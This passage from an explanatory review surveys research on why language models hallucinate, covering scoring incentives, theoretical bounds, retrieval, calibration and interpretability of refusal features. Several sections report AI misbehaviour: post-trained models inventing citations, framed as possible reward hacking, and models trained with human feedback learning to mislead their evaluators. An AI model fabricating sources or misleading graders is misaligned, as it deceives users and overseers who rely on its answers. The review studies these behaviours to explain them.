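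Some leaderboards have begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model answers half the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 40%, one more guess would raise its expected score under these weights only if the guess were at least about 63% likely to be right. The index therefore discourages many guesses on that test, but the other 85% of the weight comes from tests that mostly score completed tasks and correct answers. The two models at the top of the index in November both had hallucination rates above 50%.

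### Invented citations before and after post-training

If post-training rewards guessing, models should make things up more often after it than before. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this with citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. An invented reference could be an example, since it looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

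The study tested three open base models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and OLMo 2, and three later training stages of each, for 12 models in all. The later stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and the final release. Each model answered 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi publicly recorded the predictions and methods before running the models.

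Fabrication rose with post-training. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation went from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases.

Base models rarely cited anything, so they had little opportunity to invent sources, and the low starting figure doesn't mean they were careful. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

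Changing only the prompt, and not the model, gives a more informative result. Naboulsi asked every question in four ways, including a neutral version and one that requested at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with an invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

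The difference between the two changes is 47.8 percentage points. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of asking for citations depends on whether the model has had post-training.

A request for citations might produce longer answers, which have more room for errors. A third version of the prompt tested this by asking for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of these answers, 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for citations, so length explains only part of the rise. The fourth version said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Across all 12 models, 32% of answers included a citation under that prompt, compared with 68% under the neutral one.

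#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works. A model is unlikely to have memorised these, so if training rewards answers that look well sourced, it would be especially likely to encourage invented references. But fabrication about obscure works did not rise significantly faster than fabrication about famous ones.

The original test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three models, which raised the chance to 83%. The prediction failed again, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The interaction with the request for citations remained, at 41.5 points. The fall among base models was not universal, though. One of the added models, Qwen2.5-72B, which its developer labels a base model, invented citations at a rate of 72% when asked for them,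 against 48% for the neutral prompt.

The timing of the increase also weakens the case for reward as the main cause. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, and 17 times as high after preference training and in the final release. Most of the rise thus came during fine-tuning, when models imitate examples and receive no reward for their own answers. The models may have learned from those examples that a good answer includes references, without learning to omit references when they had none.

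Measurement error affects the size of these results more than their direction. Naboulsi identified invented citations by searching databases and then having a language model with web access review the doubtful cases. When Naboulsi checked this process against 150 citations labelled by hand, its results matched about 72% of the labels after weighting, and it had misclassified some invented citations as real. The figures above correct for those misclassifications. Without the correction, the interaction is 33.5 points instead of 47.8. Nobody else labelled the sample, and the models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026.

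Naboulsi's answer to whether invented citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven." Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. A post-trained model has learned to do what a prompt asks, so if the prompt asks for two references, it supplies two, whether or not it can recall any. A model could learn this over-compliance without being rewarded specifically for inventing sources.

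### What graders prefer

Like tests, the people or models that grade answers during post-training may give a model an incentive to guess. If these graders prefer confident, well-sourced or agreeable answers and seldom check the facts, training will favour such answers even if developers ignore leaderboards.

Naboulsi cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. People evidently rewarded some answers for being convincing rather than correct, which is a reason to expect confident falsehoods to survive post-training. But this finding doesn't directly measure how people rate an honest "I don't know" against a confident guess.

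Automated graders also have weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as right, even in mathematics. Naboulsi built a deliberately naive grader that scored only surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names were, not whether a source existed. When it compared answers from the OLMo 2 base model with those from the final release, it chose the final release's answer 86% of the time.

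Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs of answers with the same number, the figure fell to about 52%, and most pairs were ties. A reward that counted sources without checking them would favour the models that invented more sources. But the naive grader was built for the experiment, and the study gives no evidence that the developers of these models used a similar reward.

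### Do test scores shape training?

Developers usually run tests like SimpleQA to measure a model, and the scores, unlike training rewards, don't adjust its weights. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They propose that tests influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and so tend to keep whatever raises accuracy.

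Kalai and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Santosh Vempala, who presented their work in a talk in December 2025, called it "entirely theoretical". To show that the pressure is real, researchers would need records of developers rejecting a method for reducing hallucinations because it also reduced accuracy. In one counterexample, OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's. Anthropic has also begun to report a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

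The scoring argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, because there the score is the training reward. If the check gives one point for a correct final answer and zero for everything else, training shifts the model towards guessing whenever a guess is sometimes right. Experiments are needed to show how far this habit spreads from mathematics and programming, where such checks are common, to questions about birthdays.

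The results from Gekhman and colleagues and from OpenAI described earlier show that post-training can change how often models abstain, but they don't isolate the effect of reward. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, vary only the penalty for a wrong answer, and compare how often each copy hallucinates on new questions. Naboulsi similarly concludes that proving that reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training.

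Even if right-or-wrong scoring causes guessing, open rubrics may not fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing otherwise. Their scoring also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 15 June, but I'm not sure", which gives the user a possible answer without presenting it as fact.

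## Would complete and correct data end hallucination?

Training text can be entirely correct and still leave out most people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues therefore assume that every statement in the training text is true, and ask whether a base model that learned from it would still produce false statements.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will produce certain kinds of error even if its training text contains none. A model that always answers "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only recites passages from error-free training text. But pretraining doesn't produce models like these, because both are bad at predicting text they haven't seen.

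### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In the test, half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors picked at random, with every plausible error equally likely.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and to reject it otherwise. There are then two error rates:

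- The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the rule wrongly accepts or rejects.
- The false-output rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.

The theorem connects them:

false-output rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. When both are small, the model's output is false at least about twice as often as the rule misclassifies a statement.

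The factor of two comes from the design of the test. The rule can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts a false statement. The model then produces that statement with a probability above 1/E. The same statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, because the E errors share half the test equally. The model therefore produces it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.
- It rejects a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements that the rule rejects make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also devotes about 30% of its output to statements with such low probabilities. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false.

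For an unknown birthday, the bound is almost exact. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects every date. Half the test items are true, so it misclassifies half the test. If the model must give a date, the theorem implies that it will be wrong at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.725%, of the time. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

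The term V/E is small here because a question about a birthday has many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, which has one wrong answer for each right one, this version of the bound gives no information.

### Why pretraining keeps models calibrated

The term δ is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that have a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to close this gap because closing it improves the model's predictions.

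Suppose 60% of real text is above the threshold but only 50% of the model's output is. Multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by 1.5, then rescaling all probabilities to total 100%, would raise the model's share to 60% and lower the average training penalty by about 0.02. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training penalty under this kind of adjustment. If δ is not zero, some adjustment would still reduce the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum.

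This is a weak form of calibration. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero even if it contained no information about the language. The model that only recites its training text avoids false statements but fails the requirement. Its δ is large because some real text is new, and the model never produces new text.

The argument holds only if the model has the capacity to make the adjustment and training continues to minimise the same penalty. Post-training often optimises for other goals, so the theorem does not imply that an assistant such as ChatGPT must hallucinate.

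### Estimating what the data leave out

To turn this result into a hallucination rate for birthdays, we need to know how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the text itself using Good-Turing estimation, a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. If she covers one entry at random, there is a 20% chance that its species appears nowhere else on the list, in which case the species would be new to someone who had seen only the other 99 birds. The next bird she sees therefore has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not on her list.

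Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of the training examples give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. The first figure is a share of examples rather than people, because one person's birthday, such as Einstein's, may appear in thousands of them. This estimate holds only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

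The theorem allows for a model with a perfect memory that correctly answers every question about a fact it saw once in training. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how much is missing from the training data. For the missing facts, the proof in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' paper treats an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training finished. This is possible because training never touched that date, and it means no training method can prepare a model for the draw.

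With at least 99% probability, the hallucination rate in this simplified setting satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term accounts for random variation in which examples entered the training text.

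If s is 20%, E is 364 and δ is zero, the lower bound with 100 million examples is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With one million, the allowance for chance grows to 11.8%, which reduces the bound to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a particular calibrated model can keep its rate below an upper limit. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, except when it abstains.

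| Training examples | No calibrated model can do better than | One calibrated model does no worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |

The figure for one million examples is lower because the proof guarantees less with less data, not because less data makes a model more truthful. With 100,000 examples, the allowance for chance exceeds 20%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

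Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem either. The theorem holds no matter how many statements such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" the text contains. A calibrated model would abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text, and any date it did give for an unseen person would still be a guess.

Correcting the training text helps with errors that the model copies, such as common misconceptions. Completing the text reduces the number of missing facts. The text is already largely complete for country capitals, which appear in many documents, but it cannot include private birthdays or events after the training cutoff.

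Even complete data would leave other errors. Books and articles are usually listed in several places, such as library catalogues and authors' websites, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet models still invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which fits the earlier evidence that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. They also give the example of asking a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message. More text would not help a model that cannot carry out the calculation.

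### Testing the bound on small models

The companies that build chatbots rarely publish their training text, so researchers have tested the theory on models they trained themselves. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. They call a fact that appears exactly once a "monofact".

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. The facts were lists from a film database, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model learned from 10,000 such lists and then generated 10,000 more. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%.

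A rate of 50% can still fit the theory. The predicted minimum at that point is 100% minus miscalibration, and the models became worse calibrated as the share of monofacts rose. The result supports the predicted relationship, but it isn't a strict test of the formula, which Miao and Kearns say they used as a guide.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Data with fewer monofacts again led to fewer hallucinations. They also repeated some of the biographies to make the models worse calibrated. The theory allows a badly calibrated model to hallucinate less, and in one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%.

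Repetition made the model more confident about facts it had seen and so less likely to produce new combinations. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without repetition continued to improve slightly. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained with repetition may bring up the repeated facts too often.

The 40% reduction did not carry over to all four models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Repetition is therefore unproven as a remedy for large models, although the link between monofacts and hallucination held in every model tested.

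### Saying what the data do not contain

A later result does not depend on calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training statements are true, every false statement the model produces must be new, so it cannot hallucinate without innovating.

The reverse does not hold automatically, since a new statement can be true. Das and Srivastava add two assumptions. True statements are rare among all plausible ones, and nothing the model has learned helps it tell an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. New statements then resemble random draws from a collection that is almost entirely false. With a probability of at least 1 − d,

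hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d × U))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, U is the number of plausible statements missing from the data, and d is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Suppose K is 1,000, U is a million and d is 5%. The expression in brackets is then 0.98. If a model makes new statements 20% of the time, at least 19.6% of its output is false, with 95% probability.

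Das and Srivastava show that more training data alone cannot end hallucination while the model keeps producing new statements. An earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala (2024) left that possibility open because, under similar assumptions, its guarantee of hallucination weakened as the training data grew. More data can give the model more true statements to repeat, but on these assumptions it does not make the model's new statements any more reliable.

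The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which fits birthdays but not arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer 17 + 38 even if that sum was missing from its training text. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that new statements in general are usually false. A model also has to produce new statements to summarise a user's document in its own words.

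The paper's experiments also differ greatly from ordinary chatbot use. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a human judge and several language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text that doesn't read like a review is often closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the result is weak evidence about hallucination as defined here.

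### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no improvement in data or training could eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that gives one output for each input, and they assume a "ground truth" that specifies the only correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, it fails to match the ground truth on at least one input.

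Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. The method lists every model in one direction and every question in the other, then constructs a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. With only three models and three questions, it might look like this:

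| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Ground truth | No | Yes | No |

The ground truth is the opposite of each answer in bold, so each model gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to infinitely long lists and then show that each model can be wrong on infinitely many questions.

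Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could use a calculator and a database of answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which pretraining pushes towards calibration.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they use different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the correct answer is "gold". Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as valid. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise argues that "I don't know" differs from the ground truth but should not simply count as a wrong answer.

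Xu and colleagues accept that a model that always abstains never hallucinates, but they argue that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". For example, the calculator gives 11 as the answer to 3 + 8, which is right in ordinary arithmetic but wrong if we define a ground truth in which the correct output is something else.

The theorem therefore covers a model that must learn from examples alone, whatever the truth is. Kalai and colleagues ask about false statements in the actual world, where a designer can build in the rules of addition. This is closer to the definition used here, since a user who receives a correct sum is not misled, even if that sum would be false in another world.

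Some difficult problems are real, however. Xu and colleagues point out that no program can decide every question of a certain kind in formal logic. Other problems take too long, such as listing every string of 50 letters from a two-letter alphabet, which would require more than a quadrillion entries. A chatbot that produced an incomplete list would fail the task, but it would hallucinate only if it presented the list as complete.

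#### The cost of abstaining

A database with a calculator avoids hallucination by refusing nearly every question a person might ask. The harder problem is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026) studies this for yes-or-no questions in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, and does not count abstentions as hallucinations.

In a formal theory of arithmetic that includes multiplication, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura applies a known result from mathematical logic that no program that always finishes can output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every disprovable one. A program that always finishes and makes no errors must therefore sometimes abstain even though a proof or disproof exists. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because a program can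 settle every statement in that theory.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. Any system that reasons consistently and always answers will hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problem, some of them in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, the system needs some way of giving up on a problem. The paper does not apply the theorem directly to current language models because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense.

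These results show that abstention has a drawback in the hardest cases, but not how often those cases arise. Imamura explicitly separates the theorem from measured hallucination rates. A question about someone's birthday, for example, is unlikely to involve the limits of mathematical logic.

#### Infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof of the impossibility theorem but challenge its practical importance. For example, a model could make mistakes only on questions longer than a million words. There are infinitely many such questions, but hardly anyone would ask one.

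Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough high-quality training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. They conclude that the impossibility theorem cannot explain the errors people see in practice, which they attribute to the data or the algorithms.

This result supports the idea that better data would help, but "enough" data may be an unrealistic amount. The proof makes no assumptions about patterns in the correct answers. Without patterns, a model can be reliable only on questions its data cover, so the data must include almost every question that people are likely to ask. This agrees with the birthday bound, in which hallucination also falls towards zero as the missing facts become rare.

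*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents another impossibility theorem, which treats a model's components as competitors, each with partial knowledge of the answer. Under certain conditions, combining their contributions must either produce more confidence than the components justify or sacrifice another desirable property, such as using all the relevant knowledge. Karpowicz calls this excess confidence a hallucination even when the answer is true, and says the result does not show that every model or query must fail. The theorem therefore does not establish that false statements are inevitable.

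### What happens when models can look things up

If missing facts are the problem, a system with retrieval can look them up when the user asks a question. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to such a system, because the model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. They think retrieval could be effective but leave open how well it would work on real tasks.

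Das and Srivastava suggest why retrieval might not be enough to end hallucination. They treat the retrieved documents as an extension of the training data. If the system makes statements that appear in neither the documents nor the training data, it is still innovating and can hallucinate. They present this as a possible explanation and do not measure any system that uses retrieval.

Legal research provides a practical test, because court rulings are public and lawyers need to cite them accurately. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that had access to case law. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. They did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, so retrieving case law appears to have helped, but it fell far short of ending hallucination.

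The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims. The second kind of error matters because a real citation can make a false claim look trustworthy. For example, a tool might find a real ruling but miss that a higher court later overturned it. Some of the queries were deliberately difficult, so the rates may not match a lawyer's everyday experience.

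Searching the whole web does not remove these errors either. The best system in the HalluHard test described earlier could search the web, yet about 30% of its checked claims were false or unsupported. That figure is not comparable with the one from the legal study because it counts claims rather than whole answers. Both studies are strong evidence that access to documents does not guarantee a true answer. Because they predate the leading models of late 2026, they are weak evidence of how often current chatbots fail.

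A retrieval system may return the wrong document or miss the right one, and the model may misread what it receives or add details of its own. Supplying the scientists' profiles nearly eliminated the TrapQA errors described earlier, but those questions needed only a simple comparison of two short texts. Legal questions often require a tool to find several rulings and work out how they relate, which leaves more room for error.

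Some questions are not answered in any document. A search for a private person's birthday may return nothing, or the birthday of someone else with the same name. The model then has to detect that the results do not answer the question, and abstain.

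## Does the model know when it does not know?

The second dispute is over whether a model has any usable sign that it lacks an answer. Experiments since 2022 have found such a sign for many questions, but not for all.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence: the probabilities a model gives its tokens, the confidence it states when asked (such as "I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or abstaining. These can disagree, for example when a model's token probabilities are well calibrated but its stated confidence is not.

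To be useful, a calibrated signal also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning can be calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The usual measure of this separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Early tests of self-assessment

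Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions and treated the probability the model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated across many subjects. The researchers also tried replacing the last option with "none of the above", which is the closest thing to abstaining in a multiple-choice test. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

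Next, the researchers used a second prompt to show each model its own answer to a question and ask whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Without examples, most ratings were near 50%.

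Showing the model alternative answers helped it judge whether a given answer was correct. One sample prompt asks whether James Monroe was the third US president and lists four other answers, two of them Thomas Jefferson. Models were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, perhaps because a model already rates its own mistakes as plausible.

In a harder test, the model had to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The researchers drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict what share were right. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its probabilities were often badly calibrated on these new tasks.

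Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar ability but different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions depended at least slightly on what that particular model had learned.

### What post-training does to calibration

The same study briefly examined models trained with human feedback, which at first appeared very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this, so the training had exaggerated the models' confidence but had not erased the information it carried about whether their answers were right. With two options, that setting lowers a probability of 99% to about 86% without changing which option ranks first.

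OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning from human feedback, but less closely afterwards. The match also varies between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), exam answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

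Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran over 650 such experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

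The researchers also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between answers was much worse. This fits the view that training for preferred answers damages calibration, though the evidence comes from one small model. By contrast, Naboulsi found that most of the rise in invented citations came during fine-tuning on example answers, so a model may begin to invent more before its calibration gets much worse.

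Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration in much the same way as Kalai and colleagues. A badly calibrated model could still lower its training penalty by adjusting its probabilities. To make this adjustment for whole answers, the model needs some estimate of its likely answer before it writes the first token.

They predicted that calibration would fail when the model could not make that estimate. As predicted, base models became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because the final answer then depends on steps not yet written. On simple word problems, the models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of samples gave it.

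This is good evidence that base models carry information about their own uncertainty. However, a user who asks only once can't see how much 50 answers would vary.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is would be simpler, but its answer is often uninformative. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their output probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does.

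Leading models do better, but their results vary. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models beat the human tester, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Because the test used only 200 questions and one human tester, the comparison with people is rough.

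*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for the cause of overconfident wording. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, in which researchers can often find a pattern, called a direction, that tracks some property of the text or the answer. One direction tracked how likely the answer was to be right, and another tracked the confidence the model stated. The two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. Adjusting the second to match the first made stated confidence four to seven times better calibrated. Those models, at least, had information about how likely their answers were to be right, but their wording did not reflect it.

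Good calibration alone does not prevent hallucinations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it answers. To avoid these errors, the model has to abstain when its confidence is low.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a trigger in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model that is easier to interpret because it uses 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Many features are active only for a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a person. They traced which features activated or suppressed others, then tested their conclusions by altering the original model.

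One of their examples was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When the researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The apology came from "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

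To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic reports in its plain-language account that the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. Changing only the signal that normally indicates whether an answer is available, without adding any information about Batkin, was enough to produce a hallucination.

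The model can also answer wrongly instead of declining when no one has intervened. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on the team, it declined to answer. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

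Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of declining to answer even though it could not recall one of his papers. Something similar might explain why three chatbots invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers. This is speculative, and those chatbots use different models from the one Lindsey and colleagues studied.

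Some results did not fit this explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

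### Recognising names in Gemma

An earlier study of Google's open Gemma 2 models found a matching signal with a different method. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

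Here x is the internal state, each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means nearly all the a's are zero. A direction found this way often corresponds to one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for directions that were present almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones. The best of these directions worked for all four categories. One was present for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

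The researchers tested whether these directions affected the answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state as it runs. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction made it decline only slightly less often overall, but in one example led it to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

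The directions came from the base model, but they also controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. So pretraining seems to have produced the signal, and post-training seems to have connected it to declining. Later parts of the model normally collect facts about a name from its position in the prompt. Adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less on that position, which partly explains its effect.

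The signal had little influence on the models' answers about their own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the model was sure it knew a name, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that would predict errors on questions the chat models answered rather than refused. The best direction in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, so it would miss many errors.

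### Errors that resemble recall

A signal that tracks familiar names may fail when a familiar name causes the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears very often alongside Chicago. Unlike an invented birthplace for an unknown person, this error uses a strong association that the model learned.

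The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual statements to complete. To sort its errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name of the person in the statement to the answer. If this changed the output probabilities a lot, they counted the error as driven by an association. There were 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

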